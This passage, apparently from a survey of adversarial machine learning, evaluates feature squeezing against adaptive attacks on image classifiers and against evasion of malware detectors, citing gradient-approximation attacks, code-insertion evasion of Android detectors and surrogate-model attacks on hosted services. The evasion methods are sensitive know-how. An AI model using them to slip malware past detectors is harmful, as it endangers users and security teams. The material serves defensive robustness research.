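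A fair test would have searched within the limit from the start. BIM, for example, clips after each step, so later steps can make up for what clipping removed. Such a search might spread moderate changes over hundreds of pixels and push the few mid-grey ones across the cut-off, whereas clipping a finished attack cuts back changes that were chosen without the limit.

Chen and colleagues ran a search of this kind against rounding alone on another network. With a limit of 0.3 and two brightness levels, accuracy was 75.39%, so the attack succeeded on at most about a quarter of the digits. The complete detector should be at least as hard to defeat as its rounding step, because its threshold is so low that the network has to make the same mistake on the rounded copy. A proper search might therefore beat the detector on more than 1% of digits, but probably not on most of them.

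The reply also covered only MNIST. Xu and colleagues explain that they did not run the attack on the colour detectors because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code. Those detectors have much looser thresholds. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.1402, while the attack images of He and colleagues averaged 0.168. He and colleagues attacked a detector with different squeezers, so this does not settle how the final one would have done. But lowering the threshold was part of the defence on MNIST, whereas the final CIFAR-10 detector has a higher threshold than the one they attacked.

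### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

An attacker may not even need to include the squeezers in the search. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* strengthened ordinary attacks on the unsqueezed model and tested them against the same models and thresholds that Xu and colleagues had used. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, $\kappa$, which is the margin by which the network's raw output for the wrong class, before conversion to probabilities, must exceed its output for every other class before the attack counts as finished. With a small $\kappa$, the image ends up just inside the wrong class, where a slight disturbance can bring it back. A larger $\kappa$ pushes it deeper, so the squeezed copies are more likely to stay in the wrong class.

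On CIFAR-10, the attack evaded the joint detector at these rates:

| Confidence $\kappa$ | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class | Average L2 distance, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.37 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.95 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.71 |

Xu and colleagues used a setting of 10, where the zeros for targeted attacks match their detection rates of 100%. Detection rates fell sharply at higher settings. An iterative version of FGSM evaded the detector on every image with an L∞ budget of 0.07 when any wrong class counted as a success. It needed a budget of 0.3 to produce a chosen class. A change of 0.07 is about 18 brightness levels, more than double the common limit of 8/255. The paper describes the resulting photographs as having minimal visual distortion.

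A related attack, EAD, also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which encourages it to leave many pixels unchanged. It evaded the detector more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack at low values of $\kappa$. On MNIST with a $\kappa$ of 20, EAD succeeded on 80% of untargeted attempts, compared with 15% for Carlini-Wagner.

None of the MNIST results contradicts the claim about a limit of 0.3, because the average largest change ranged from 0.568 to 0.997. Iterative FGSM needed a budget of 0.9 to succeed on every untargeted image, and perturbations that large visibly spoiled the digits. The results also provide another check on the adaptive attack in the reply, since both attacks faced the same detector without a limit on the perturbation. The table gives success rates, with average L2 distances in brackets.

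| Goal | Adaptive attack, as run by Xu and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa$ = 30 | Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa$ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% (2.80) | 64% (3.02) | 87% (3.59) |
| Next class | 44% (4.14) | 67% (3.97) | 97% (4.94) |
| Least likely class | 24% (4.67) | 91% (4.81) | 100% (5.72) |

When the target was the next class, an attack that ignored the detector succeeded more often than one designed to defeat it, and with a smaller perturbation. When the target was the least likely class, it succeeded almost four times as often with a perturbation of about the same size. The two groups used different samples of 100 digits, but that can hardly explain the gap. The adaptive search must therefore have been far from the best available attack.

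### Approximating the gradient of a rounding step

The weak point in that search was rounding, which the attack of He and colleagues could only check and not steer around. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a general remedy in 2018, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the prediction, and the backward pass works out how each input value affected it. BPDA keeps the real squeezer in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. Because a rounded image looks much like the original, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. For a squeezer $Q$ and a loss $J$, this gives

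$$\nabla_x J\big(g(Q(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z J\big(g(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = Q(x)} .$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded one.

The one-pixel model answers A below 0.45 and B above it. With 4-bit rounding, a pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.400, and the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker instead uses the bare model's gradient at 0.400. If the model's underlying score rises smoothly with brightness, this gradient points towards brighter values. A step of 0.01 takes the pixel to 0.43, which still rounds to 0.400, so the prediction doesn't change. But the attacker keeps the unrounded value, so a second step in the same direction takes the pixel to 0.44, which rounds to 0.467 and changes the answer to B.

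The approximation is inexact, so an attack may need more steps than usual. The paper reports that using the smooth function in both passes, instead of keeping the real squeezer in the forward pass, was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. He and colleagues had used a similar approximation for rounding, with an optimiser that computed gradients as if the rounding step were absent.

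The researchers used BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, two of five input transformations that another group had proposed as defences for ImageNet classifiers. That group had full access to the model but failed to break them. With BPDA, and averaging over random choices where a transformation was random, the researchers reached every target class they chose and reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of the five, at the smallest budget in the original study. These defences replaced the input with a transformed copy and did not compare predictions, so the result applies to squeezers, not the complete detector. Against that detector, BPDA would supply the missing gradient for the rounded copy, while the median filter and non-local means already have gradients.

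Rounding was still causing the same kind of error in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them and that a leading security conference had accepted. After he broke the original code, its designers added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth gradient, but the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini corrected this with BPDA. His attack then succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image when the defence rounded pixels to one decimal place (11 levels), and on 21% of MNIST images when it rounded them to 0 or 1.

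The 21% is close to the quarter of digits that Chen and colleagues fooled. These two independent attacks both took rounding into account and still failed on most black-and-white digits, and Carlini attributes the remaining protection to rounding alone. He notes that only 13% of attacks had succeeded against rounding alone in a 2017 evaluation, and concludes that Sabre weakened the protection. That comparison was probably unfair, because the 13% matches the BIM result of Xu and colleagues, whose attacker did not know about the rounding.

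A later version of Sabre rounded to eight levels without smoothing. This made the gradients exactly zero, so the standard attack made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Carlini switched the rounding off while preparing the adversarial images and back on for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. This method is even simpler than BPDA, and works when the rounding intervals are small compared with the changes an attacker can make.

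### Standards for an adaptive test

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and many failed even against static attackers. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had considered typical of adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. An attacker can therefore evade a detector that relies on such a property by making adversarial examples that lack it.

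*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that a convincing claim should name a distance measure, a limit on the perturbation and what the attacker knows, and then report accuracy under those conditions. The adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to see the new version and try again. This last requirement applies to the reply by Xu and colleagues, who changed the model and the threshold but reused the old attack, adjusting only its target threshold.

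The defender should also score each image against the attack that works best on it, instead of averaging over attacks. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can use either succeeds on every image. The headline detection rates for feature squeezing are averages over eleven attacks, so they don't measure how well it detects an attacker who can choose the best attack for each image.

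Carlini's review of Sabre adds several checks that need little work. A many-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and the defender should try at least one attack that uses no gradients. Removing each component in turn shows which one provides the protection. Running many nearly identical attacks adds little. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because an attacker can turn any image solid grey. The Sabre paper claimed about 93% at that budget. Carlini deliberately had a language model find this error by giving it a published checklist and a screenshot of the paper.

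### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, given unlimited computing time, detection has an advantage over correct classification of at most a factor of two in the size of perturbation it can withstand. Many researchers had turned to detection because they assumed that noticing an attack was easier than classifying the attacked image correctly.

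A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or raises an alarm. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never raises an alarm. The classifier runs the detector on an image $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's answer if there is no alarm. Otherwise, it searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that raises no alarm and returns the class the detector gives that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

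The proof that this classifier withstands every attack within $\epsilon/2$ is short:

1. An attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, moving it by at most $\epsilon/2$.
2. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
3. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search always finds an acceptable image, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it.
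4. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead. But $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector accepted it, so its class must be correct.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector raises an alarm whenever the classifier would assign a different class to some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input.

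This classifier is too slow to use because it has to search every nearby image, but the argument is still useful for testing whether a detector's claim is plausible. If the claim at some budget implies a classifier far better than any known at half that budget, then either the detector's designers have made an unannounced breakthrough or the claim is wrong. The construction uses no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing time does. This is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof, so the argument can cast doubt on a claim but can't refute it. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers well beyond the best available.

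Tramèr's list for ImageNet includes feature squeezing. He credits it with at least 67% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.0, counting alarms on attacked images as correct, while the best classifier achieved 54% at a distance of 0.5. The 67% is hard to reproduce. His formula subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. With the overall figures that Xu and colleagues published, this gives about 46% if only the model's first answer counts, and about 66% if the correct class can be anywhere in its top five. Tramèr therefore seems to have used the more generous top-five measure. If the 54% counts first answers only, as is usual, the comparison exaggerates the accuracy claimed for feature squeezing.

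The same calculation for MNIST gives about 94%, assuming the overall detection rate holds for every attack within a limit of 0.3. That would imply a classifier with 94% accuracy at 0.15, which is plausible because Tramèr lists a known classifier with 94% accuracy at the larger limit of 0.25. The test therefore gives no reason to reject the MNIST claim, but it does not confirm it.

Detectors with a mathematical guarantee perform as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and one certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255.

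### Recent tests of input transformations

*DRIFT* (2025) tested transformations on four image classifiers against attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The attacks used BPDA and averaged over random choices. Accuracy fell close to zero under both PGD and AutoAttack with JPEG compression and with BaRT, which applies random transformations. The paper's own defence, which also transforms the input, kept about 60% accuracy on one of the models under the same attacks. That figure comes from the defence's designers, and the record of earlier defences is a good reason to wait for an outside test.

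*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild an image with a neural network, and criticised researchers for often making no honest effort to attack their own methods. It tested several adaptive attacks on these defences. Some used BPDA with the simplest replacement, which treats compression as if it returned the image unchanged. Others took gradients through a second network trained to imitate the compression. This second approach and PGD applied directly to the whole system were the two most effective attacks. A defender who had tried only the simplest replacement would probably have overestimated how robust the compression was.

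## Changing features indirectly

Unlike someone who submits an image, an attacker who writes malware, spam or hostile network traffic cannot set the features directly. The attacker edits an object, and the defender computes the features from it. Write $o$ for the object, $\varphi$ for the function that extracts its features and $Q$ for the squeezer. The model receives

$$z = Q(\varphi(o)) .$$

If $o$ is a program, one entry of $\varphi(o)$ might be the number of times it calls some function, and $Q$ might group such counts in tens. The attacker needs an edit that keeps the program working and moves $z$ to a value that the model classifies as harmless. Finding such an edit does not require knowing the exact value of any feature.

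### A count binned in tens

Suppose the squeezer rounds each count down to a multiple of ten, so that every count from 10 to 19 becomes 10. If a program makes 12 calls, the attacker can add up to seven more and the model still receives 10. An eighth added call brings the count to 20, and the model then receives 20.

Reaching the next bin takes one to ten added calls, depending on where the count starts, and 5.5 on average if counts are evenly spread. Adding ten always works, so knowing the exact count saves at most nine calls, and 4.5 on average.

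Bins can make an attack easier as well as harder. We can see this by comparing how many calls an attacker must add with and without bins, using a linear model in which each extra call lowers the malware score by the same amount.

| Calls needed with exact counts | Average needed with bins of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 45.5 |

An attacker who needed anywhere from one to ten extra calls now needs 5.5 on average, because crossing a bin's edge counts as ten calls. Averaged over all needs from one to ten, the number of calls is unchanged, much as the average change was for evenly spread pixel values. Bins therefore protect mainly against very small edits, and only if each additional call is a burden to the attacker, whereas a call that does nothing can be repeated with almost no effort. Wider bins take more calls to cross, but they carry the usual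 risk to accuracy.

A ceiling on the count gives firmer protection. If the last bin is "50 or more", a program that already makes 60 calls stays in that bin however many the attacker adds. This matters because attackers can often only increase a feature. Removing a call may break the program, while adding one usually does no harm. *Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a study of rare feature values in malware detectors, tested an attack tool that can change 68 of the 135 PDF features used, 33 of them only upwards.

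The coarsest useful squeezer records only whether a count is zero. An attacker who can only add calls then cannot change a feature that is already present, but can change an absent one by adding a single call. Squeezing a present-or-absent feature further would merge its two values into a constant, which is the same as deleting the feature. A defender can still merge several of these features into one, such as "makes at least one of these five calls". Adding one of the five then has no effect if the program already makes another.

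### One edit moves several features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a formal account of attacks on objects. Their starting point is that an attacker can compute features from a program but usually cannot work backwards from a desired list of features to a program that has it. The attacker has to search among edits, and the edited object must meet four conditions:

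- The attacker can carry out the edit automatically.
- The object keeps the behaviour that matters, such as a program's malicious function.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The attack survives ordinary clean-up, such as compressing an image or removing unused code from a program.

Removing unused code from a program before extracting its features is a kind of squeezing, because it turns many different programs into the same simpler one.

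Meeting these conditions has side effects. To add one function call, for example, an attacker may also have to add valid arguments and import a library, and the detector may measure those too. If $x = \varphi(o)$ and the attacker wants to change the features by $\delta$, an edit $T$ actually produces

$$\varphi(T(o)) = x + \delta + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the side effect. It may help or hurt the attack, and adding the same code to two programs can produce different side effects.

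Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on an object can succeed only if some permitted change to its features would fool the model. Such a change is also enough if the attacker knows edits to the object that produce any permitted combination of feature values. An attacker can do this with an image's pixels, but generally not with a program.

Pierazzi and colleagues did not study squeezers, but their formula shows that squeezing also helps the attacker in one respect. A coarse bin removes small side effects as well as small attacks. If the attacker aims for a count of 20 and a side effect makes it 23, the model receives the same value as long as both counts fall in the same bin, so the attacker doesn't need to hit an exact number, which would be harder.

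Editing network traffic also has side effects. Padding a packet, for instance, changes its length, the total size of the connection and the average packet size. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such dependencies usually prevent attackers from applying gradient attacks directly to packets. It adds that researchers who published attacks on real packets did not test whether the altered traffic still does its damage. The paper's argument does not depend on squeezing.

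### Android apps

Each Drebin feature is either present or absent, so rounding cannot help, but a defender can force the attacker to change more features. Drebin adds up the weights of the features an app has, plus a constant, and classifies the app as malware if the total is zero or more. Demontis and colleagues proposed a hardened version, Sec-SVM, that spreads the weights more evenly, so that no single feature can lower the total by much. When Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM, they capped each weight at 0.25. An app with a total of 3 then needs at least 13 added features to pass as benign.

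Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both versions with full knowledge of the classifier. Their method copies code from benign apps into malware, where it never runs but still adds features. They used the test malware that each classifier had detected, 5,330 apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM, from a collection of about 170,000 apps. Every app that their tools modified without a software error evaded detection. The method is designed to keep the malicious function intact, but they tested only that the modified apps installed and ran on an emulator.

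Sec-SVM forced the attackers to change more features, but this barely affected the size and other statistics of the apps, probably because each piece of copied code brings several features with it. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Counting changed features therefore greatly overstated the difficulty of the attack. Better tools can also make attacks easier. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier code-copying attack broke most of the apps it modified, with failures after ten or more changes on average, whereas evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changes.

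Tian and colleagues could not bin Drebin's features, so they merged rare ones. They then tested a mimicry attack, which gives malware the features of a benign app and, if that fails, those of a different benign app. On the first try, the attack evaded a neural network trained on 558 merged features in 37.4% of cases, compared with 49.1% for a network trained on 1,000 unmerged features chosen for their importance. After thirty tries, it had evaded the merged-feature network more often, in 96.6% of cases compared with 85.8% for the other network.

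Adding PAD-SMA, a defence that combines adversarial training with a separate detector for adversarial examples, reduced the thirty-try attack success rate for merged features to 25.6%. Much of this improvement may be due to a weak attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA with an attack designed for present-or-absent features. The attack succeeded in 36.34% of cases with fewer than ten changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% without a limit. In earlier tests, 15 gradient attacks without a limit had success rates below 16.55%.

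Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of features rather than working apps, so real attacks could succeed less often. Their results show that rounding can make an attack look weaker than it is, as it did with images. Gradient attacks produce fractional values, which the attacker must convert to 0 or 1. On an undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 49.45% of cases with the best earlier conversion method and in 100% with a better one.

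### Windows programs and PDF files

Count features give a squeezer more detail to remove. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tested a McAfee detector that measures how often a program calls each of 491 Windows functions, with each count scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack only adds calls. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and altered 12 features, the detection rate on 28,874 malware samples fell to 9.9%.

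They also tried the attack on a real program, using a surrogate model to choose which function to call. The detector was 98.43% confident that the original program was malware. Its confidence fell to 88.88% after a researcher added one call to the source code, and to 0% after eight. If the detector had grouped call counts into bins of ten, one added call would usually have had no effect, but eight would have moved most starting counts into a new bin, and ten would have moved all of them. The test covered only one program, but it shows how easy it can be to add repeated calls.

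Huang and colleagues then compared four defences, including the detector that Xu and colleagues had proposed for images.

| Defence | Clean files passed | Unaltered malware detected | Adversarial malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 88.3% | 30.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 58.6% | 43.8% (uncertain) | 55.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 42.8% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| Dimensionality reduction | 67.4% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
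| Adversarial training | 99.5% | 88.8% | 93.1% |

Squeezing raised detection of adversarial malware by 25 percentage points, but it also raised the share of clean files flagged as malware from 3.6% to 41.4%, which is too many false alarms for any antivirus product. Adversarial training did far better on both measures, although it had the advantage of using examples from the same attack.

The 43.8% figure is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues describe it as a drop in malware detection, but their table lists it as a true negative rate. If it is the share of unaltered malware that the squeezing detector did not flag as adversarial, then the detector flagged 56.2% of unaltered malware and 55.4% of adversarial malware, so it could not distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues do not say which squeezer they used, and a different one might have worked better.

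Tian and colleagues tested several squeezers by training a separate neural network on each kind of squeezed features, whereas the detector of Xu and colleagues needs no retraining. They measured how often a mimicry attack succeeded on PDF files within one, ten or thirty tries.

| Treatment of PDF features | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Logarithm | 47.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
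| Six bins | 32.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Present or absent | 23.0% | 76.5% | 93.5% |
| Merging rare values | 20.5% | 76.0% | 97.5% |

These are the best results for squeezing against edited files. Accuracy on unaltered files hardly changed, and reducing features to present or absent cut the attacker's success rate on a single try by more than half. One likely reason is that many features can only increase, so the attacker could no longer change those already present. But even this squeezer failed in 93.5% of cases when the attacker had thirty tries.

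The same squeezers protected Windows programs less well. Tian and colleagues used an attack that tries different edits and learns from the detector's outputs, with 60 queries for each of 100 programs. It succeeded every time without squeezing, 93.75% of the time with six bins and 89.8% with present-or-absent features. Attackers could also switch to features that the squeezer protected poorly. With the logarithm and the present-or-absent features, a cosmetic change to names inside the file was enough for more than 82% of the malware to evade detection.

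Counts in software are also hard to squeeze because they are very unevenly distributed. The number of writable sections in a program file, for example, runs from 0 to 86, but Tian and colleagues treated values above 5 as outliers. Rounding this feature to 4 bits, as Xu and colleagues did with pixels, would produce 16 levels about 5.7 apart. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 would become identical, and most of the higher levels would contain almost no files.

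Levels with few training examples are useful to attackers. A model can give a rare value a large weight without making many mistakes in training, so an attacker who reaches that value can change the prediction sharply. In one Windows dataset, programs with more than 1,607 references to the system registry were very likely to pass as benign. Merging such values with more common ones prevents this, so bins for counts should follow the distribution of the data instead of being evenly spaced.

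Merging and bundling rare values gave little protection by itself on Windows programs. A network trained on data squeezed this way was still evaded in 83.5% of cases. Training it further on samples with randomly inserted rare values reduced this to 37.2% on average, though individual runs ranged from 8.5% to 85.6%. Tian and colleagues also combined squeezing with PAD-SMA and tested it against an attack that adds content from benign programs. The attack's success rate fell from 86.8% with PAD-SMA alone to 56.3% with squeezing added, and to 25.6% with the further training as well.

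### Sequences of calls

Some detectors examine the order in which a running program calls functions, not just how often. A squeezer cannot round the items in such a sequence, because they are names. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) therefore merges calls with similar roles. For example, Windows has two versions of the function that reads a user's name, and the squeezer treats both as the same call.

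The defence finds similar calls by giving each of 314 functions a position in a 32-dimensional space, using a method that places words with similar contexts close together. It repeatedly merges the closest functions until 157 groups remain, then replaces each call with the most central member of its group. The alarm works as in the image detector, with a threshold of 0.18, the largest difference in the model's confidence found in the training data.

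Choosing the number of groups involves the same compromise as choosing the number of brightness levels. With about 105 groups, the squeezer merged unrelated functions and accuracy fell by 7%. With about 210, the detector caught 5% fewer attacks.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the defence on a recurrent network that reads calls in windows of 140. The attacks could only add calls, up to 93 in each window. The table shows the share of adversarial sequences that either triggered an alarm or failed to fool the model.

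| Attack | Stopped without squeezing | Stopped with squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 77.03% | 99.14% |
| White-box, unaware of the squeezer | 0% | 86.96% |
| Through a surrogate model | 0.01% | 48.57% |
| White-box, aware of the squeezer | 0% | 38.76% |

The informed attacker added only calls that represent their own groups, which squeezing leaves unchanged, and checked the result against both versions of the sequence. This is equivalent to moving a count all the way into the next bin. The attack stopped after ten rounds, so an attacker that ran more rounds might have succeeded more than 61% of the time.

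Squeezing was still the best of the defences that Rosenberg and colleagues tested against informed attackers. The others stopped between 11% and 27% of attacks. Squeezing also had only minor drawbacks, reducing accuracy on ordinary programs from 91.81% to 90.81% and doubling the time needed for each prediction. It may have done better because it limits which additions can affect the model, whereas several of the other defences rely on the attacker making only small changes.

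### What the attacker pays

Squeezing can make indirect modification harder, but it does not prevent it. How much harder depends on how much each addition hinders the attacker. Code that never runs is almost no hindrance, and Pierazzi and colleagues could add it in bulk. Calls that do run take time, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that malware often has to act quickly, for example to encrypt files before the user notices. Too many extra calls can also make a program stand out to other monitoring tools. Wider bins should help most where additions greatly slow the malware or make it much easier to detect.

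Squeezing can also force the attacker to make more tries. In the PDF test with present-or-absent features, 23% of first tries succeeded. Within ten tries, 76.5% of files got through, compared with the 93% expected if every try had the same independent chance of success, so some files were harder to disguise than others. As with images, failed tries alert the operator unless the attacker has a private copy of the detector.

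Rosenberg and colleagues argue that stopping 85% of attacks is valuable when an attacker needs one particular program to succeed, because replacing that program takes a lot of work. They concede that it is not enough against an attacker who has many malicious programs and needs only one to get through, though they consider this case less realistic. If each program's chance of success is independent, an attacker with the 13% success rate measured without knowledge of the squeezer would have a 75% chance of getting at least one of ten programs through. With the informed attacker's 61% success rate, the chance would be 94% with only three programs.

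## Attacking through a surrogate model

Many attackers have no copy of the model they want to fool, but they can send it inputs and read the answers. Against a system that uses feature squeezing, such an attacker can:

- train a surrogate model on ordinary labelled data, without the squeezer, and hope that attacks prepared on it transfer
- train a surrogate on the defended system's own answers, so that it imitates the model and the squeezer together
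- use the answers to work out which squeezer the defender chose, then attack with that knowledge.

### Surrogates trained without the squeezer

Perturbations computed on an ordinary surrogate don't account for squeezing, so the attack is static and relies on an inexact copy of the target model. Squeezing works best against static attacks, and some surrogate attacks will fail anyway because the two models differ. The detection rates that Xu and colleagues published might therefore seem like cautious estimates for this case.

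They may be too optimistic, because attacks that transfer tend to be strong. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested JSMA on handwritten digits in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Averaged over several surrogates, the target misclassified 14.7% of the images when the attack turned 56 of the 784 pixels white, and 55.5% when it turned 224 white. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has a reason to push images deep into the wrong class, where squeezing is less likely to return them to the correct class. The high-confidence attacks in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* evaded the CIFAR-10 detector this way, although they used full access to the model.

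Squeezing also offered little protection in the few tests that used a separate model. It did not help against the FGSM images that Lin and colleagues prepared on a second network, and it only weakened the speech attack by Zhang and colleagues. Handwritten digits are safer because 1-bit rounding erases moderate changes, whichever model the attacker used to choose them.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

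Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the target's training data. The attacker starts with a few plausible inputs, such as ten examples of each digit, labels them with the target model, and trains a surrogate on those labels. The attacker then creates more inputs, labels them the same way, and trains again.

The choice of new inputs matters. Papernot and colleagues first tried random noise, and the surrogates learned nothing useful from it. They then used the surrogate itself to choose. For an image $x$ that the target labelled as class $c$, the new image is

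$$x_{new} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big),$$

where $F_c$ is the surrogate's output for class $c$ and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The step follows the directions in which the surrogate's output changes, so the target's label for the new image helps to show where its class boundaries lie. Each round doubles the collection. A hundred starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

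The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test images, and it reached 81.20% accuracy. They applied FGSM to it with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. They repeated the test with a second surrogate, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This surrogate was only 67.00% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the resulting images, because a surrogate can be poor at the task as long as its class boundaries resemble the target's.

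They then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to probabilities) as the surrogate. The table shows how many FGSM images each service misclassified. The budget was again 0.3.

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
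| 2,000 (refined method) | neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The refined method saves queries by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds. It also reverses the direction of the step from time to time.

These query counts are now mainly of historical interest. The targets were small digit classifiers with no defence, and Amazon's was itself a logistic regression. Even then, harder tasks took more queries. For a classifier of German traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues started from 500 or 1,000 images, and six doublings bring that to 32,000 or 64,000. At the same budget, the target misclassified 64% to 69% of the adversarial images.

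Imitating a model well enough to attack it is easier than copying it exactly. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) cites a 2016 demonstration in which Tramèr and others extracted models from the online services BigML and Amazon with relatively few calls. Neural networks are harder to copy. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) reports that earlier methods needed between a thousand and ten million queries to copy a digit-recognition network with only about 1,000 parameters. They also needed inputs and outputs of much higher precision than an image service offers.

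Some models are also harder to imitate than others. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of model it studied except decision trees. In the tests by Papernot and colleagues, a neural network trained with the alternating step agreed with a decision tree on only 61% of test digits, compared with 84% to 89% for the other types. They suggest the tree's abrupt jumps may be the reason. A model behind a rounding step also has jumps, so rounding may make it somewhat harder to imitate.

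### Usable gradients from a rounded model

If the defender rounds every input, the target has no useful gradient, but a surrogate trained on the target's outputs does. In the earlier one-pixel example with 4-bit rounding, the target's output switches from A to B at 0.433, the boundary between two rounding cells. A neural network trained on these outputs changes smoothly from A to B around 0.433. At 0.42, where the target's gradient is zero, the surrogate's gradient points towards brighter values. The attacker has found where the output changes without knowing that there is a squeezer.

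Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this effect on other defences that mask gradients. Defensive distillation stopped FGSM when they computed the attack directly on the defended model, but not when they computed it on a surrogate. Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. The table shows how often FGSM fooled an adversarially trained digit classifier.

| Budget in training | Budget of the attack | Attack computed on the target | Attack computed on a surrogate |
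|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the top two rows, the attacker did much better with less access, which is a sign of masked gradients. In the bottom two rows, the surrogate gave little or no advantage. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate bypasses defences that only protect against very small changes, but not defences that make a model withstand larger ones.

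Rounding pixel values masks the model's gradients, but an attacker can use a surrogate's gradients instead. Rounding also removes changes too small to alter the rounded value, even if the attack was prepared on a surrogate. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues computed for rounded images of digits therefore also cover such attacks. Rounding removes much less of the attacker's change from photographs.

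In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained surrogates on the answers of nine defences. The nine did not include feature squeezing, but two of them resemble it. Feature Distillation applies a modified form of JPEG compression, and ComDefend uses neural networks to compress each pixel from 24 bits to 12 and rebuild the image. They measured how many percentage points each defence added to an ordinary network's accuracy under attack. The attacker had between 1% and 100% of the original training images and access to the target's labels.

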